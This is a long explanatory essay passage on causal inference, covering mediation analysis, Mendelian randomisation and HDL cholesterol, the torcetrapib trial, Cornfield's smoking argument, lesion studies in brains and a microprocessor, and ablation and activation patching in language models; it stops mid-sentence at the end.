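To study the route from a treatment to an outcome, researchers usually pick a candidate mediator, M, and try to divide the total effect into the part that goes through M and the part that doesn't. *Semiparametric Mediation Analysis with Separately Observed Mediator and Outcome under Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) gives the standard definitions. Let M(1) be the value that a person's mediator would take with the treatment and M(0) the value it would take without. Y(1, M(0)) is then the outcome the person would have if they got the treatment while the mediator stayed where it would have been otherwise. Averaging over people:

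natural direct effect = average of Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))

natural indirect effect = average of Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. But no ordinary trial produces the situation described by Y(1, M(0)), because treated participants have the mediator value M(1) and untreated participants have M(0). Any estimate of the average Y(1, M(0)) therefore has to come from comparing different people, who may differ in other ways too.

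A common procedure is to regress the outcome on the treatment and the mediator together. If the coefficient on the treatment falls to zero once the mediator is in the model, researchers conclude that the mediator carries the whole effect. The following case shows how badly this can go wrong, even in a perfectly run trial with no measurement error. T is 1 for treated people and 0 for the rest, and the researchers assign it at random. U is a trait that nobody measures. The true equations are:

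M = T + U
Y = −2T − 2U

Say that Y is a change in a symptom score, M is a marker in the blood, and U is 0 for half of the people and 1 for the other half. There are then four kinds of participant:

| Treatment T | Trait U (unmeasured) | Marker M | Symptom change Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −4 |

The average change is −3 among treated people and −1 among untreated people, so the trial gives the correct treatment effect, a 2-point reduction in symptoms. Because the marker M equals T + U, the symptom change equals −2M in every row. A regression of Y on T and M therefore fits perfectly, with a coefficient of 0 for the treatment and −2 for the marker. The treatment raises the marker by 1, so the whole 2-point benefit appears to pass through the marker.

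None of the treatment's effect passes through the marker. M doesn't occur in the equation for Y, and a drug that raised the marker directly would leave everyone's symptoms unchanged. The true direct effect is −2 and the true indirect effect is 0. The regression goes wrong because it compares people with the same marker value. Among those with M = 1, the treated people lack the trait and the untreated people have it. The treatment appears useless in this group because the trait lowers symptoms as much as the treatment does. M is a common effect of T and U, so adjusting for it creates an association between them, even though random assignment had made them independent.

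A larger trial wouldn't show whether the marker carries the effect. If the marker carried all of it, with M = T + U and Y = −2M, the table would be exactly the same. Anything such a trial could record would fit both a mediator that carries the whole effect and one that carries none of it. The indirect effect is therefore not identifiable, meaning that the evidence and the stated assumptions don't fix a single value for it. The marker resembles unit B, which copied another unit but was never read by a later step, except that here the copying is perfect. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to change M by some means other than T, or measure U.

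Randomised data can't determine the direct and mediated effects exactly when something unmeasured affects both mediator and outcome, or when participants don't take the treatment they were assigned. In *Nonparametric Bounds in Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, Liang and Wu (2025) calculate upper and lower bounds on these effects and apply them to a randomised study of help with job searches. Such bounds show how much the data leave uncertain, but they can be too wide to be much use. In the symptom example, any bounds based only on the trial's data would have to include both 0 and −2.

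Another approach is to estimate a different quantity. The treatment may alter a further variable that affects both the mediator and the outcome, as when a blood-pressure drug also leads people to exercise more. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Unmeasured Treatment-Induced Confounding* (2026) handles this with "interventional" effects, which replace each person's own mediator value with a random draw from the values the mediator would take in the population with or without the treatment. These effects still have a clear meaning when nobody has measured the altered variable. But they don't mean the same thing as the effects they replace, and they don't add up to the total effect.

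An interventional indirect effect can differ from zero even when the treatment changes nobody's outcome through the mediator. Suppose that in half of the population the treatment raises the mediator from 0 to 1, but the mediator has no influence on the outcome. In the other half the mediator does influence the outcome, but it stays at 0 whatever the treatment. If no measured characteristic separates the two halves, the random draws that define this effect will give raised values to some of the people whose outcomes respond to them, and the effect will not be zero. This is a sensible answer to a question about shifting the mediator across a population, but a wrong account of what the treatment did in anybody's body.

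The remaining option is to find something that changes the mediator on its own. *Semiparametric Mediation Analysis* takes this approach, using variables called instruments, which affect the outcome only through other variables. In medicine, many instruments are genes.

### Genes as natural experiments

HDL particles carry cholesterol in the blood, some of it away from the artery walls, and people with more HDL cholesterol have fewer heart attacks. *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction* (Voight, Peloso and colleagues, 2012) reports that, in observational data, each standard deviation increase in HDL cholesterol was associated with an odds ratio of 0.62 for a heart attack (0.58 to 0.66). For a rare disease, an odds ratio is close to a relative risk. If the association reflected an effect of HDL cholesterol itself, drugs that raised it should have prevented many heart attacks.

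A child gets one of each parent's two copies of a gene, and which of the two is a matter of chance. If a variant of some gene raises HDL cholesterol, inheriting it is therefore a bit like being assigned to the treatment group of a lifelong trial. Disease later in life can't change the gene, and a person's diet or income can't either. Mendelian randomisation compares people with and without such variants. The simplest version divides the variant's effect on the outcome by its effect on the exposure:

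effect of exposure = (difference in outcome between carriers and non-carriers) ÷ (difference in exposure between them)

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mendelian Randomization Methods for Causal Inference*, list three conditions for using a variant in this way. The variant must be associated with the exposure, must not be associated with unmeasured confounders of the exposure and the outcome, and must affect the outcome only through the exposure. An exact figure for the effect requires a further assumption, such as that the exposure has the same effect on everyone.

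Researchers can directly check only the association between variant and exposure, and a weak association makes the estimate unreliable. The variant may not be independent of confounders, because populations with different ancestry often differ in both their genes and their rates of disease, or because parents' genes shape the home in which their children grow up. The requirement of a single route fails if the variant also affects the disease without going through the exposure, which geneticists call horizontal pleiotropy. In the symptom example, this would be a gene that changes M but also changes Y directly.

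St-Pierre, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Mendelian Randomization Estimation using Weighted Quantile Regression*, note that many genetic variants, perhaps most, are pleiotropic, meaning they are associated with several traits. They distinguish variants that affect the outcome directly from variants that affect a heritable confounder, which then affects both exposure and outcome. Heritable confounders are the harder problem because they can make the variants with the largest effect on the exposure also appear to have the largest effect on the disease, just as a real causal effect would. St-Pierre, Yang and colleagues combine the variants by weighted quantile regression, which is similar to taking a median, and present the method as robust to both problems. Such methods can tolerate some bad instruments, but they still need assumptions about how those instruments are bad.

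Voight and colleagues immediately encountered pleiotropy. Of 15 variants that raise HDL cholesterol, six were associated with fewer heart attacks, but all six also changed LDL cholesterol or triglycerides, another kind of fat in the blood. Those changes could have caused any benefit, so the researchers looked for variants that affected HDL cholesterol alone. They found one in the gene for the enzyme endothelial lipase. About 2.6% of people carry it, and their HDL cholesterol is 0.29 standard deviations higher.

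If HDL cholesterol protected the heart as strongly as the association suggested, the carriers' odds of a heart attack should have been about 0.87 times those of other people (0.62 raised to the power 0.29). Voight and colleagues tested this in 20,913 people who had had heart attacks and 95,407 who had not, and found an odds ratio of 0.99 (0.88 to 1.11). They also combined 14 common variants into a score. A rise of one standard deviation in HDL cholesterol due to the score gave an odds ratio of 0.93 (0.68 to 1.26), compared with 0.62 in the observational data. The method did detect the expected harm from LDL cholesterol, so it wasn't simply unable to detect effects.

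The score's interval is wide enough to allow a modest benefit. Voight and colleagues also checked the endothelial lipase variant for other effects but could not rule them all out, and an unnoticed harmful effect could in principle hide a benefit. But studying people with inherited low HDL cholesterol gives a similar result. *HDL in Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease* describes a Danish study in which carriers of certain ABCA1 mutations had HDL cholesterol 17 mg/dL lower throughout their lives. In the adjusted observational data, a difference of that size was associated with a 70% higher risk of heart disease. The carriers' odds ratio was 0.93, with a wide interval of 0.53 to 1.62. The two genes alter HDL cholesterol in opposite directions and by different biological routes, so it is unlikely that both have hidden side effects that cancel its influence. It is much more likely that the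 amount of cholesterol in HDL has little effect of its own, and that the adjusted association came from something else that accompanies it.

### The torcetrapib trial

The ILLUMINATE trial had tested the same idea a few years earlier with torcetrapib, a drug that blocks CETP, a protein that transfers cholesterol out of HDL. The trial assigned 15,067 patients at high cardiovascular risk to torcetrapib with a statin or to the statin alone. Over a year, torcetrapib raised HDL cholesterol by 72% and lowered LDL cholesterol by 25%. Under the usual interpretation of the associations, both changes should have helped the patients.

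The organisers stopped the trial in December 2006 because more patients were dying on the drug. The hazard ratios, published in 2007, were 1.25 for major cardiovascular events (1.09 to 1.44) and 1.58 for death from any cause (1.14 to 2.19). *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics* reports absolute increases of 1.2 percentage points in cardiovascular events and 0.4 in deaths.

Because the trial was randomised, it provides good evidence that torcetrapib caused harm. Its implications for HDL are less clear, because the drug also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg on average and increased aldosterone, a hormone that helps control salt and blood pressure. In principle, higher HDL cholesterol could have saved some patients while the drug's other effects killed more.

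The American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that the investigators had expected the rise in blood pressure to explain some of the deaths. But patients whose blood pressure rose more had lower mortality than those whose blood pressure rose less. This is weaker evidence against a role for blood pressure than it seems, for the same reason that the marker in the symptom example was misleading. The trial assigned the drug at random, but not the rise in blood pressure, so patients whose pressure rose sharply may have differed from the others in kidney function, heart function or many other respects. Deaths on torcetrapib were also more common among patients with a larger drop in potassium, but this finding has the same weakness and can't show that aldosterone caused the deaths.

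*High-Density Lipoprotein* argues that side effects alone are unlikely to explain the trial's result. If HDL protected as much as the association implied, a rise this large should have cut deaths by about 75%, with a further reduction from the lower LDL. The side effects would have had to cancel both reductions and also cause the observed harm. This is a good argument against strong protection from HDL, but a weaker one against a small benefit or one that takes longer to appear than the trial's median follow-up of 550 days.

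Other drugs that block CETP help to separate the possibilities. Dalcetrapib raised HDL cholesterol by about 40% without raising blood pressure, yet *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibitors and Cardiovascular Outcomes* reports no significant link between the higher HDL and cardiovascular events in its trial. Anacetrapib did reduce coronary events, in a trial of 30,449 people with a median follow-up of about four years. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition Reduces Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* attributes this to lower levels of apolipoprotein B, a protein found on LDL and related particles, and the earlier failures to the particular compounds. The randomised trial showed that anacetrapib worked, but it couldn't establish on its own which mediator was responsible, because the drug changed HDL and apolipoprotein B together. The apolipoprotein B explanation is credible mainly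 because separate genetic evidence supports a role for LDL and gives little support to one for HDL cholesterol.

Voight and colleagues point out that hormone therapy also raised HDL cholesterol without lowering the risk of heart attacks, and that adding niacin to a statin did the same in another trial. Treatments that raise HDL in quite different ways have not had the expected benefit, so one drug's side effects can't easily explain all the failures.

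HDL particles may still matter. People hoped that they would protect arteries by removing cholesterol from the artery walls, and a particle might do this well or badly regardless of how much cholesterol it holds at the time of a blood test. *Quo Vadis after AEGIS* describes more detailed genetic studies of the particles. Cholesterol in medium-sized HDL particles was associated with lower risk, while a larger particle diameter was associated with higher risk. These results are tentative, since genes that alter the size of HDL particles may well alter other fats in the blood too. Voight and colleagues make a similar point about a laboratory measure of how well HDL extracts cholesterol from cells. The measure is lower in people with coronary disease, but this too is only an association until someone tests whether it is causal.

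The cause of the deaths on torcetrapib is also still under study. *Forecasting off-target drug toxicity using proteomic and genetic data* uses blood samples taken from 494 participants before treatment and after three months. Half of them later died or had a heart attack, a stroke or heart failure. Proteins that torcetrapib altered are candidates for the missing steps between the drug and the deaths, and genetic variants that alter the same proteins can be used to test them one at a time.

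### Smoking before anyone knew the molecular steps

Someone could object that this standard is too strict, because scientists correctly concluded that smoking causes lung cancer long before they knew the molecular steps. If they had waited for a mechanism, many more people would have died.

By the 1950s, epidemiologists had found that smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, and the ratio persisted after adjustment for many other factors. The statistician Ronald Fisher objected in 1957 that a hidden gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer, as *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) recounts. Adjusting for measured variables cannot rule out this kind of unmeasured confounding. In *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959, reprinted 2009), Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues asked how strong the hidden factor would have to be to explain the association.

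Suppose that smoking has no effect, and that the whole association comes from a gene that a person either has or lacks. Let q₁ be the share of smokers who have it and q₀ the share of non-smokers. If carriers get lung cancer with probability r₁ and other people with probability r₀, then:

risk ratio = [r₀ + (r₁ − r₀)q₁] ÷ [r₀ + (r₁ − r₀)q₀]

If only carriers get the disease, r₀ is zero and the ratio is q₁/q₀. Cases among non-carriers add the same amount to the top and bottom of the ratio, which pulls it towards 1. The observed ratio therefore cannot exceed q₁/q₀, so to explain a ninefold risk, the gene must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. If 10% of non-smokers have it, at least 90% of smokers must. If 12% of non-smokers have it, 108% of smokers would need to, which is impossible. Zwahlen (2009), in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how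 to assess causality*, adds that the ratio for heavy smokers was about 60, which would require the gene to be at least sixty times as common among them.

Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, later removed Cornfield's restrictions to a single yes-or-no factor and to the case in which smoking has no effect at all. Let a be the largest ratio by which exposure is associated with any category of the hidden factor, and b the largest ratio by which the factor changes the risk of disease. Confounding can then inflate a relative risk by at most:

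ab ÷ (a + b − 1)

If a and b are both 3, this comes to 1.8, so the true relative risk behind a ninefold association would still be at least 5. For a hidden factor with equal a and b to explain the whole association, each would have to be about 17.5. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) describes this threshold, called the E-value, as a descendant of Cornfield's argument.

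The same calculation gives a very different answer for hormone therapy. Inverting the relative risk of 0.66 gives 1.52, which a hidden factor with a and b of only 2.4 could produce. Social and medical differences of that size are easy to imagine. However, the calculation covers only confounding, so it would not have revealed the problem with studies that enrolled women after the dangerous first years.

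Cornfield's inequality shows that a common cause could explain the association between smoking and cancer only if it were extremely strong. This does not prove that smoking causes cancer. The rest of the argument is that nobody had found or even suggested a suitable common cause, a judgement about the state of knowledge in 1959 that a new discovery could have overturned. Zwahlen notes that Cornfield and colleagues could not refute every objection. They had to weigh the evidence as a whole, including animal experiments, the rise in risk with the number of cigarettes and the agreement between studies of different designs.

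One objection was that the non-smokers who joined the studies might have been unusually healthy. Cornfield and colleagues replied that, if smoking were harmless, this difference should fade over time, but the association had grown stronger. According to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, seven cohort studies had produced a summary mortality ratio of 10.8 by 1964, when the US Surgeon General's committee gave its verdict. The ratios in individual studies ranged from 4.9 to 20.2.

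The objection is right that strong and varied evidence can establish that an exposure causes a disease while the steps in between remain unknown, although philosophers still disagree about how far such causal claims need support from evidence of a mechanism. Cornfield and colleagues correctly thought the information sufficient for public health measures. A person who quits smoking avoids everything in the smoke, so the advice to quit is sound whichever component is harmful.

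For a manufacturer trying to make a safer cigarette, however, removing one component helps only if that component contributes to cancer, and the ninefold ratio would be the same whichever component did. The developers of torcetrapib faced a similar problem. They were trying to act on one supposed step in preventing heart disease, rather than remove a known cause, so they needed to know that the step did help prevent it.

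## Removing a part: what lesions and ablations show

Researchers who study brains and neural networks can often remove a part and watch what happens, which epidemiologists can seldom do with a step in a disease. They destroy or silence a patch of tissue, or ablate a component of a network by replacing its output with something uninformative, and compare how the system performs with and without it. If performance collapses, they learn that the part made a difference, which no probe could have shown, but not what the part was doing.

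### What a removal measures

Let P be the part, r whatever takes the place of its normal activity, x the conditions of the test and Y the output. Then:

effect of removal = Y(x | do(P := r)) − Y(x)

The result of removing a part depends on how it is removed as well as on which part it is. In a neural network, researchers may set a component's output to zero (zero ablation), to its average (mean ablation), or to its value on some unrelated input (resample ablation). In a brain, a surgeon may suck out the tissue, which also cuts any nerve fibres passing through it, or inject a toxin that kills the cells and spares the fibres. Drugs can silence neurons for hours, and light can silence them for a fraction of a second. The choice of method can even reverse the result. *Methods matter* (Bell and Bultitude, 2018) reports that patients with permanent damage to the frontal eye fields are worse than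 other people at holding back eye movements, but that temporarily disrupting the same area with magnetic pulses makes people better at it.

The observed effect of removing a part also depends on the test conditions. At a medical congress in London in 1881, Friedrich Goltz showed a dog that could still walk and avoid obstacles after he had removed large parts of its cortex, while David Ferrier showed a monkey half paralysed by a small lesion of the motor cortex. *A robust role for motor cortex* (Lopes, Nogueira and colleagues, 2023) recounts the dispute and adds a modern version of it. Rats without a motor cortex crossed an obstacle course normally but were clearly impaired when the obstacles unexpectedly collapsed. Tests using only stable obstacles would have missed this impairment.

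Small details of a task can have the same effect. Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022), in *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, describe animals that had to tell rising tones from falling ones without their auditory cortex. The animals did very badly when both kinds of tone covered the same frequencies. They were only mildly impaired when the frequencies partly overlapped, because they could then tell the tones apart by the first or last frequency alone.

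When removing part P abolishes a behaviour, P is necessary only in the sense that this system, under these conditions, couldn't produce the behaviour with r in place of P. A part can be necessary in this sense without performing the operation behind the behaviour. For example, a calculator can't show a product without its display, even though the display doesn't do the multiplication.

### A radio and a microprocessor

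Yuri Lazebnik (2002), in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, makes this point with a joke about biologists who study a radio by removing its components one at a time. They find a wire whose loss stops the music and that leads to a long extendable object, which they name the Most Important Component. A rival laboratory finds a graphite object, names it the Really Important Component, and shows that some radios play well without the first object. The two camps argue until somebody discovers a switch that determines which object the radio needs.

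All these findings are true, and the catalogue would help with some repairs, such as replacing a visibly burnt-out component. But it wouldn't help with a radio whose components were merely out of tune, and it doesn't show how radio waves become sound.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran a version of the experiment on the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and other early computers. Another team had photographed the chip and reconstructed its 3,510 transistors and all their connections accurately enough for a simulation to run old video games. Jonas and Kording treated three of these games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game still started.

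Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on any game, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three. Disabling any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. Some of these were necessary for only one game, so a neuroscientist who interpreted the results as if they came from a brain might have concluded that certain transistors were specialized for Donkey Kong.

We know that this would be wrong because engineers designed the chip, and its transistors belong to circuits for simple operations, such as adding two binary digits. Suppose that one transistor is needed for a certain kind of subtraction, and that Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that performs it before its first picture appears. The transistor would then be necessary only for Donkey Kong. If we added a fourth game that also used this subtraction before its first picture, the transistor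 would no longer seem specialised, even though the chip had not changed. Similarly, breaking the 8 key on a calculator prevents 7 × 8 but not 7 × 6, although the key has no special connection with 7 × 8. We also cannot infer that the 1,565 transistors whose removal had no effect are idle, because other programs might need them.

The comparison is a bit unfair to neuroscience. A microprocessor is a general-purpose machine, and Donkey Kong and Space Invaders differ in the program it reads from memory, so no transistor would be specific to either game. Jonas and Kording accept that large mammalian brains are far more specialised than the chip, and that removing something bigger, such as the whole graphics chip, might reveal a rough division of labour. The experiment therefore leaves open how informative brain lesions are, but it shows that even with complete data and perfectly clean lesions,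 it is not valid to infer "it is for this game" from "this game needs it".

### Parts that keep other parts working

Removing a part can mislead in several ways. The part may be permissive, meaning that it keeps other parts working without supplying any of the information they use, as a battery does. A backup may compensate for the loss and hide what the part normally contributes. The removal may also disturb parts that the researchers did not target, for instance by cutting passing fibres or letting a drug leak into a neighbouring area.

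Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, call a brain area permissive if a behaviour requires its activity at the time but gets no essential information from it. They call an area instructive if it contributes information or computation that the rest of the system can't get elsewhere. A battery is a permissive part, and is easy to recognise as one because everything stops without it. A permissive part that serves only one circuit is harder to recognise, because removing it produces a selective deficit. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues found what look like two examples of this harder case.

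Their rats had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, each with its own highly consistent paw movements. Rats whose motor cortex had been destroyed could still perform this skill when tested five to ten days later, but injecting muscimol, the silencing drug from the monkey experiments, into the motor cortex of five rats severely disrupted both the timing and the movements. The injections alone would have looked like good evidence that the motor cortex controls the skill. Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* reports that the group found the discrepancy by accident, after an injection damaged one rat's motor cortex and they decided to destroy the area completely. Ten days later, with no practice in between, the rat pressed the lever correctly.

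Songbirds allowed a closer look because researchers know much more about the circuit. In zebra finches, an area called Nif sends excitatory signals to HVC, which controls the timing of the song. When Otchy and colleagues injected a drug to silence Nif in five birds, the song broke down into something like the babbling of a young bird. Injecting the same dose just above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the breakdown was not caused by the drug leaking into HVC. Yet five birds with permanent lesions of Nif sang almost normally when they started again two days after surgery.

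To find out what happened in those two days, the researchers recorded from HVC while destroying Nif with an electric current. In the four birds that lost more than 80% of Nif on one side, spontaneous activity in HVC fell sharply and recovered over several hours. The first songs after the lesion were often badly degraded. By the second day the song had recovered, and the pattern of HVC activity during singing was recovering.

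These birds had little opportunity to relearn the song by another route, and each recovered its own song. The most likely explanation is that losing Nif's input left HVC's neurons too quiet to function normally until they readjusted their own excitability. In a simulated chain of neurons, removing the input made the song slow down and stop early, and letting the neurons adjust their thresholds repaired both faults. The real birds showed the same faults and recovery. Otchy and colleagues can't exclude other mechanisms, but they have evidence of the intermediate step, which is much better than having only before-and-after observations.

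Later work is consistent with this but doesn't settle it. *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* reports no detectable change in the song when researchers used light to disturb Nif's connections in HVC for 200 milliseconds at a time during singing. HVC doesn't seem to depend on moment-by-moment signals from Nif, although the study tested only four birds and the disturbance was brief.

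An area that an animal can learn to live without is not necessarily permissive. Slonina and colleagues point out that another circuit may take over from an instructive area, or the animal may learn to solve the task with different cues. The same difficulty applies to the monkeys that compensated for a silenced parietal area within a few hundred trials. Recovered behaviour also doesn't mean that the old mechanism is back. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* describes birds that lost their song after researchers permanently muted many of HVC's inhibitory neurons. The birds eventually recovered a song very like the original, but some HVC activity stayed abnormal.

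### Two units where one would do

Suppose that units A and B both switch on when a light appears, and that an output unit fires if it receives a signal from at least one of them:

Y = 1 if A + B ≥ 1, otherwise Y = 0

With the light on, removing only A or only B leaves Y at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. Adding up the effects of the single removals would wrongly suggest that the two units contribute nothing to Y.

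In an alternative design, B stays off unless A fails. As before, removing either unit alone causes no loss, but removing both does. B now does nothing in the intact system, whereas in the original design it sent a signal every time. A researcher who records only the output can't distinguish the two designs by any combination of removals, but could do so by recording B while A is still working.

Slonina and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers inactivated the primary auditory cortex and a neighbouring area, the dorsal zone, separately and together. Only the joint inactivation produced the full deficit in locating sounds that people usually attribute to the primary area alone. In many earlier studies, researchers had probably affected both areas unintentionally.

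Removing parts in combination can reveal backups, but the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of parts removed together. The microprocessor has just over six million pairs of transistors, and revealing a backup might require removing three or four parts at once. In practice, researchers need some idea of where a backup is before they can find it by removing parts.

### Silencing the mouse visual cortex in three stages

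If behaviour recovers after a lesion, the area may have been permissive, or it may have been instructive and had a backup. Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, designed an experiment to distinguish these possibilities in mouse primary visual cortex (V1). The mice had to lick a spout whenever a striped patch appeared on a screen. The researchers varied the patch's contrast to estimate each animal's detection threshold.

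Seven mice with permanent lesions of V1 did badly the next day and recovered substantially, though not fully, over the following week. They had also lost many neurons in the visual part of the thalamus, which feeds V1, so that loss might have caused the lasting deficit. To avoid this problem, Quintana and colleagues gave 13 other mice a light-sensitive protein that let them silence V1's excitatory neurons and switch them back on at will.

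For the first six days, the light came on for a few seconds in about a third of the trials, and detection was much worse on those trials. Light had no such effect in mice without a light-sensitive protein, so the light wasn't merely a distraction. These results show that V1 has some bearing on the task, but not whether it was supplying the information or keeping another area working, as Nif does for HVC.

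Next the researchers kept the light on for whole sessions of about an hour. During a half-session trial run the mice still did badly. By the first full day their thresholds were no longer significantly different from those on trials without light. So mice can do the task without normal activity in V1, which excludes the view that nothing else could ever supply the information. Three explanations of the recovery remained:

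- V1 had been permissive, and the area that depended on it had readjusted.
- V1 had been instructive, and the mice had permanently relearned the task through another route.
- V1 had been instructive, and the mice were using another route only for as long as V1 was unavailable.

Finally, the researchers went back to silencing V1 for only a few seconds at a time. If a dependent area had readjusted for good, or the mice had permanently relearned the task, this should no longer have impaired their performance. But the deficit returned within the first half-session and was soon as large as it had been originally. That counts against both lasting changes and leaves the temporary switch as the explanation.

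The permissive account could still hold if the dependent area readjusted during silencing and then slipped back once V1 was working again. But V1 worked normally between the daily sessions of sustained silencing, so the mice should have started each session badly. They did about as well in the first fifth of a session as at the end of the previous one. This comparison could miss a readjustment that took only a minute or two, because a fifth of a session is roughly 11 minutes. Such a fast readjustment is unlikely, though, because the mice didn't recover during the half-session trial run, which gave them more than enough time.

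Another explanation also fits the results of all three stages. The light never silenced V1 completely. In recordings from three mice, brief light cut firing by 83% and sustained light cut it by 76%. The mice may therefore have learned to use the faint signal that remained in V1, then stopped relying on it once the strong signal returned. The lesion results show that some route outside V1 can support much of the task, but not that the silenced mice were using it.

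Quintana and colleagues conclude that V1 is instructive, and they describe it as the default source of the information. This is a looser sense of "instructive" than Otchy and colleagues used, because the mice apparently could get the information elsewhere. The conclusion is well supported in this looser sense, but it leaves open what V1 does with the signal. V1 might compute whether the contrast is high enough to report, or it might pass on something that the retina and thalamus have already prepared. The three stages would probably have produced the same results either way.

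### Self-repair in language models

Compensation in animals can take hours or days, and it usually involves some change in the tissue. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found a good deal of compensation in a language model even though its weights stayed fixed during the ablations. The model had 7 billion parameters and was tested on completing 1,209 factual statements.

Each layer of such a model adds its output to a running sum, and the final sum determines a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A layer's direct effect is the amount it adds to the chosen token's score. Its total effect is the change in that score when researchers ablate the layer and let later layers respond. McGrath and colleagues expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablating a layer might also disrupt later steps that depend on it. For most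 layers, it was smaller. Often a later attention layer contributed more than before, and some late layers that normally lower the chosen token's score lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these two responses together made up for about 70% of the lost contribution.

Earlier researchers had seen backup components in a smaller model and suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units, had produced them. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation because their model was trained without dropout. They warned that a weak ablation effect does not show that a component is unimportant.

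Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single attention heads, several families of models and ordinary text. They measured:

self-repair = (change in logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair when ablated, but it was incomplete and varied enormously from token to token. Sometimes the model did better without the ablated head.

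Part of the effect comes from rescaling. Before computing the logits, the model divides the running sum by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the sum smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions grow. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the remaining contributions grow by 2%. The logit becomes 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69. It has fallen by 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair. The amount of rescaling also depends on how researchers remove the head. For one head in a small model, the divisor shrank on 91% of the tokens they examined under resample ablation and on all of them under zero ablation.

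More recent papers question whether "repair" is the right word. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the capacity to compensate is already present and ablation only releases it. On this view, zero, mean and resample ablation are different doses of the same treatment, so they can give different results for the same component without any of them being wrong. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) also finds that the result depends on the method. Completely ablating a set of heads that retrieve information made their backups contribute more, but cutting only the direct connection from those heads to selected later ones didn't.

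The two-unit problem also appears in a well-studied circuit. GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads, can complete "Ann and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to" with "Ann". Three heads do most of the copying of the name, and eight others are known to act as backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried to identify the eight by ablating heads one at a time in the otherwise intact model. The resulting ranking scored 0.60, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Ranking heads by how much more they mattered once the three main heads were ablated scored 0.94.

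The backups may do little while the main heads are working, so their low ranking in the intact model isn't exactly a mistake. Whether they belong in the explanation depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to know how the model normally finds the name could perhaps leave them out, but someone who plans to disable the behaviour has to include them, because removing the three main heads would leave much of it in place.

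### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have long answered worries about single lesions by pointing to double dissociations. If damage to one area impairs task 1 but not task 2, that is a dissociation. It becomes a double dissociation if damage to another area impairs task 2 but not task 1. Bell and Bultitude note that researchers are particularly confident when they draw conclusions about function from such pairs.

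A double dissociation justifies more confidence than a single one. A single dissociation may only mean that one task is harder than the other, so any damage affects it first, but this can't explain a patient with the opposite pattern. A double dissociation also rules out a shared power supply, and general effects of surgery or illness, as the explanation for both deficits. It does this better than a size-matched control, which shows only that damaging the same amount of other tissue does less harm.

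Even so, the microprocessor has double dissociations. Removing one transistor stops Donkey Kong but not Space Invaders, and removing another does the reverse, though neither transistor is dedicated to a particular game. The table machine has thousands of double dissociations, because it stores each product in its own cell. An investigator who damaged the cell for 7 × 8 and then the cell for 8 × 7 might infer that the machine has a separate procedure for each multiplication, but it uses the same procedure to read both cells.

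A double dissociation shows that two tasks don't depend on exactly the same parts. The parts that differ may be stored items, input channels or separate supplies to two circuits, just as easily as separate mechanisms. Failing to find a double dissociation doesn't show that two tasks share a mechanism, because backups may be compensating for the damage.

Jonas and Kording suggest making lesions more informative by having the system do only one thing. If the processor had repeated a single arithmetical operation instead of running a whole game, the transistors whose removal stopped it would have formed a much more meaningful group. They add that this is extremely difficult with brains, since even a simple task involves attention, perception and movement. Recording how a damaged system fails, and not only whether it does, also helps. For example, the table machine and the adding machine both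 stop without their memory chips but make different errors when the damage is smaller.

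## Inserting a state: what a successful patch or stimulation shows

Instead of ablating a component, researchers can replace its activity with something informative, such as its activity on a different input, and check whether the output changes to match. This is called activation patching in neural networks, and neuroscientists do something similar when they stimulate neurons to make an animal move or choose. A success shows that the inserted state can drive the output under the test conditions. Even when the patch works perfectly, though, the system may normally produce the output in a different way.

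### How activation patching works

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain the method with landmarks. A language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher runs the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt (the source) and stores the activations of one component. They then run it on the Colosseum prompt (the target), overwrite that component's activations with the stored ones, and let the later layers run. If the model now answers "Paris", the copied state was enough to change the answer.

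Often the answer doesn't switch but the probabilities move, so researchers measure how far. Let p be the probability of the source's answer in each of the three runs:

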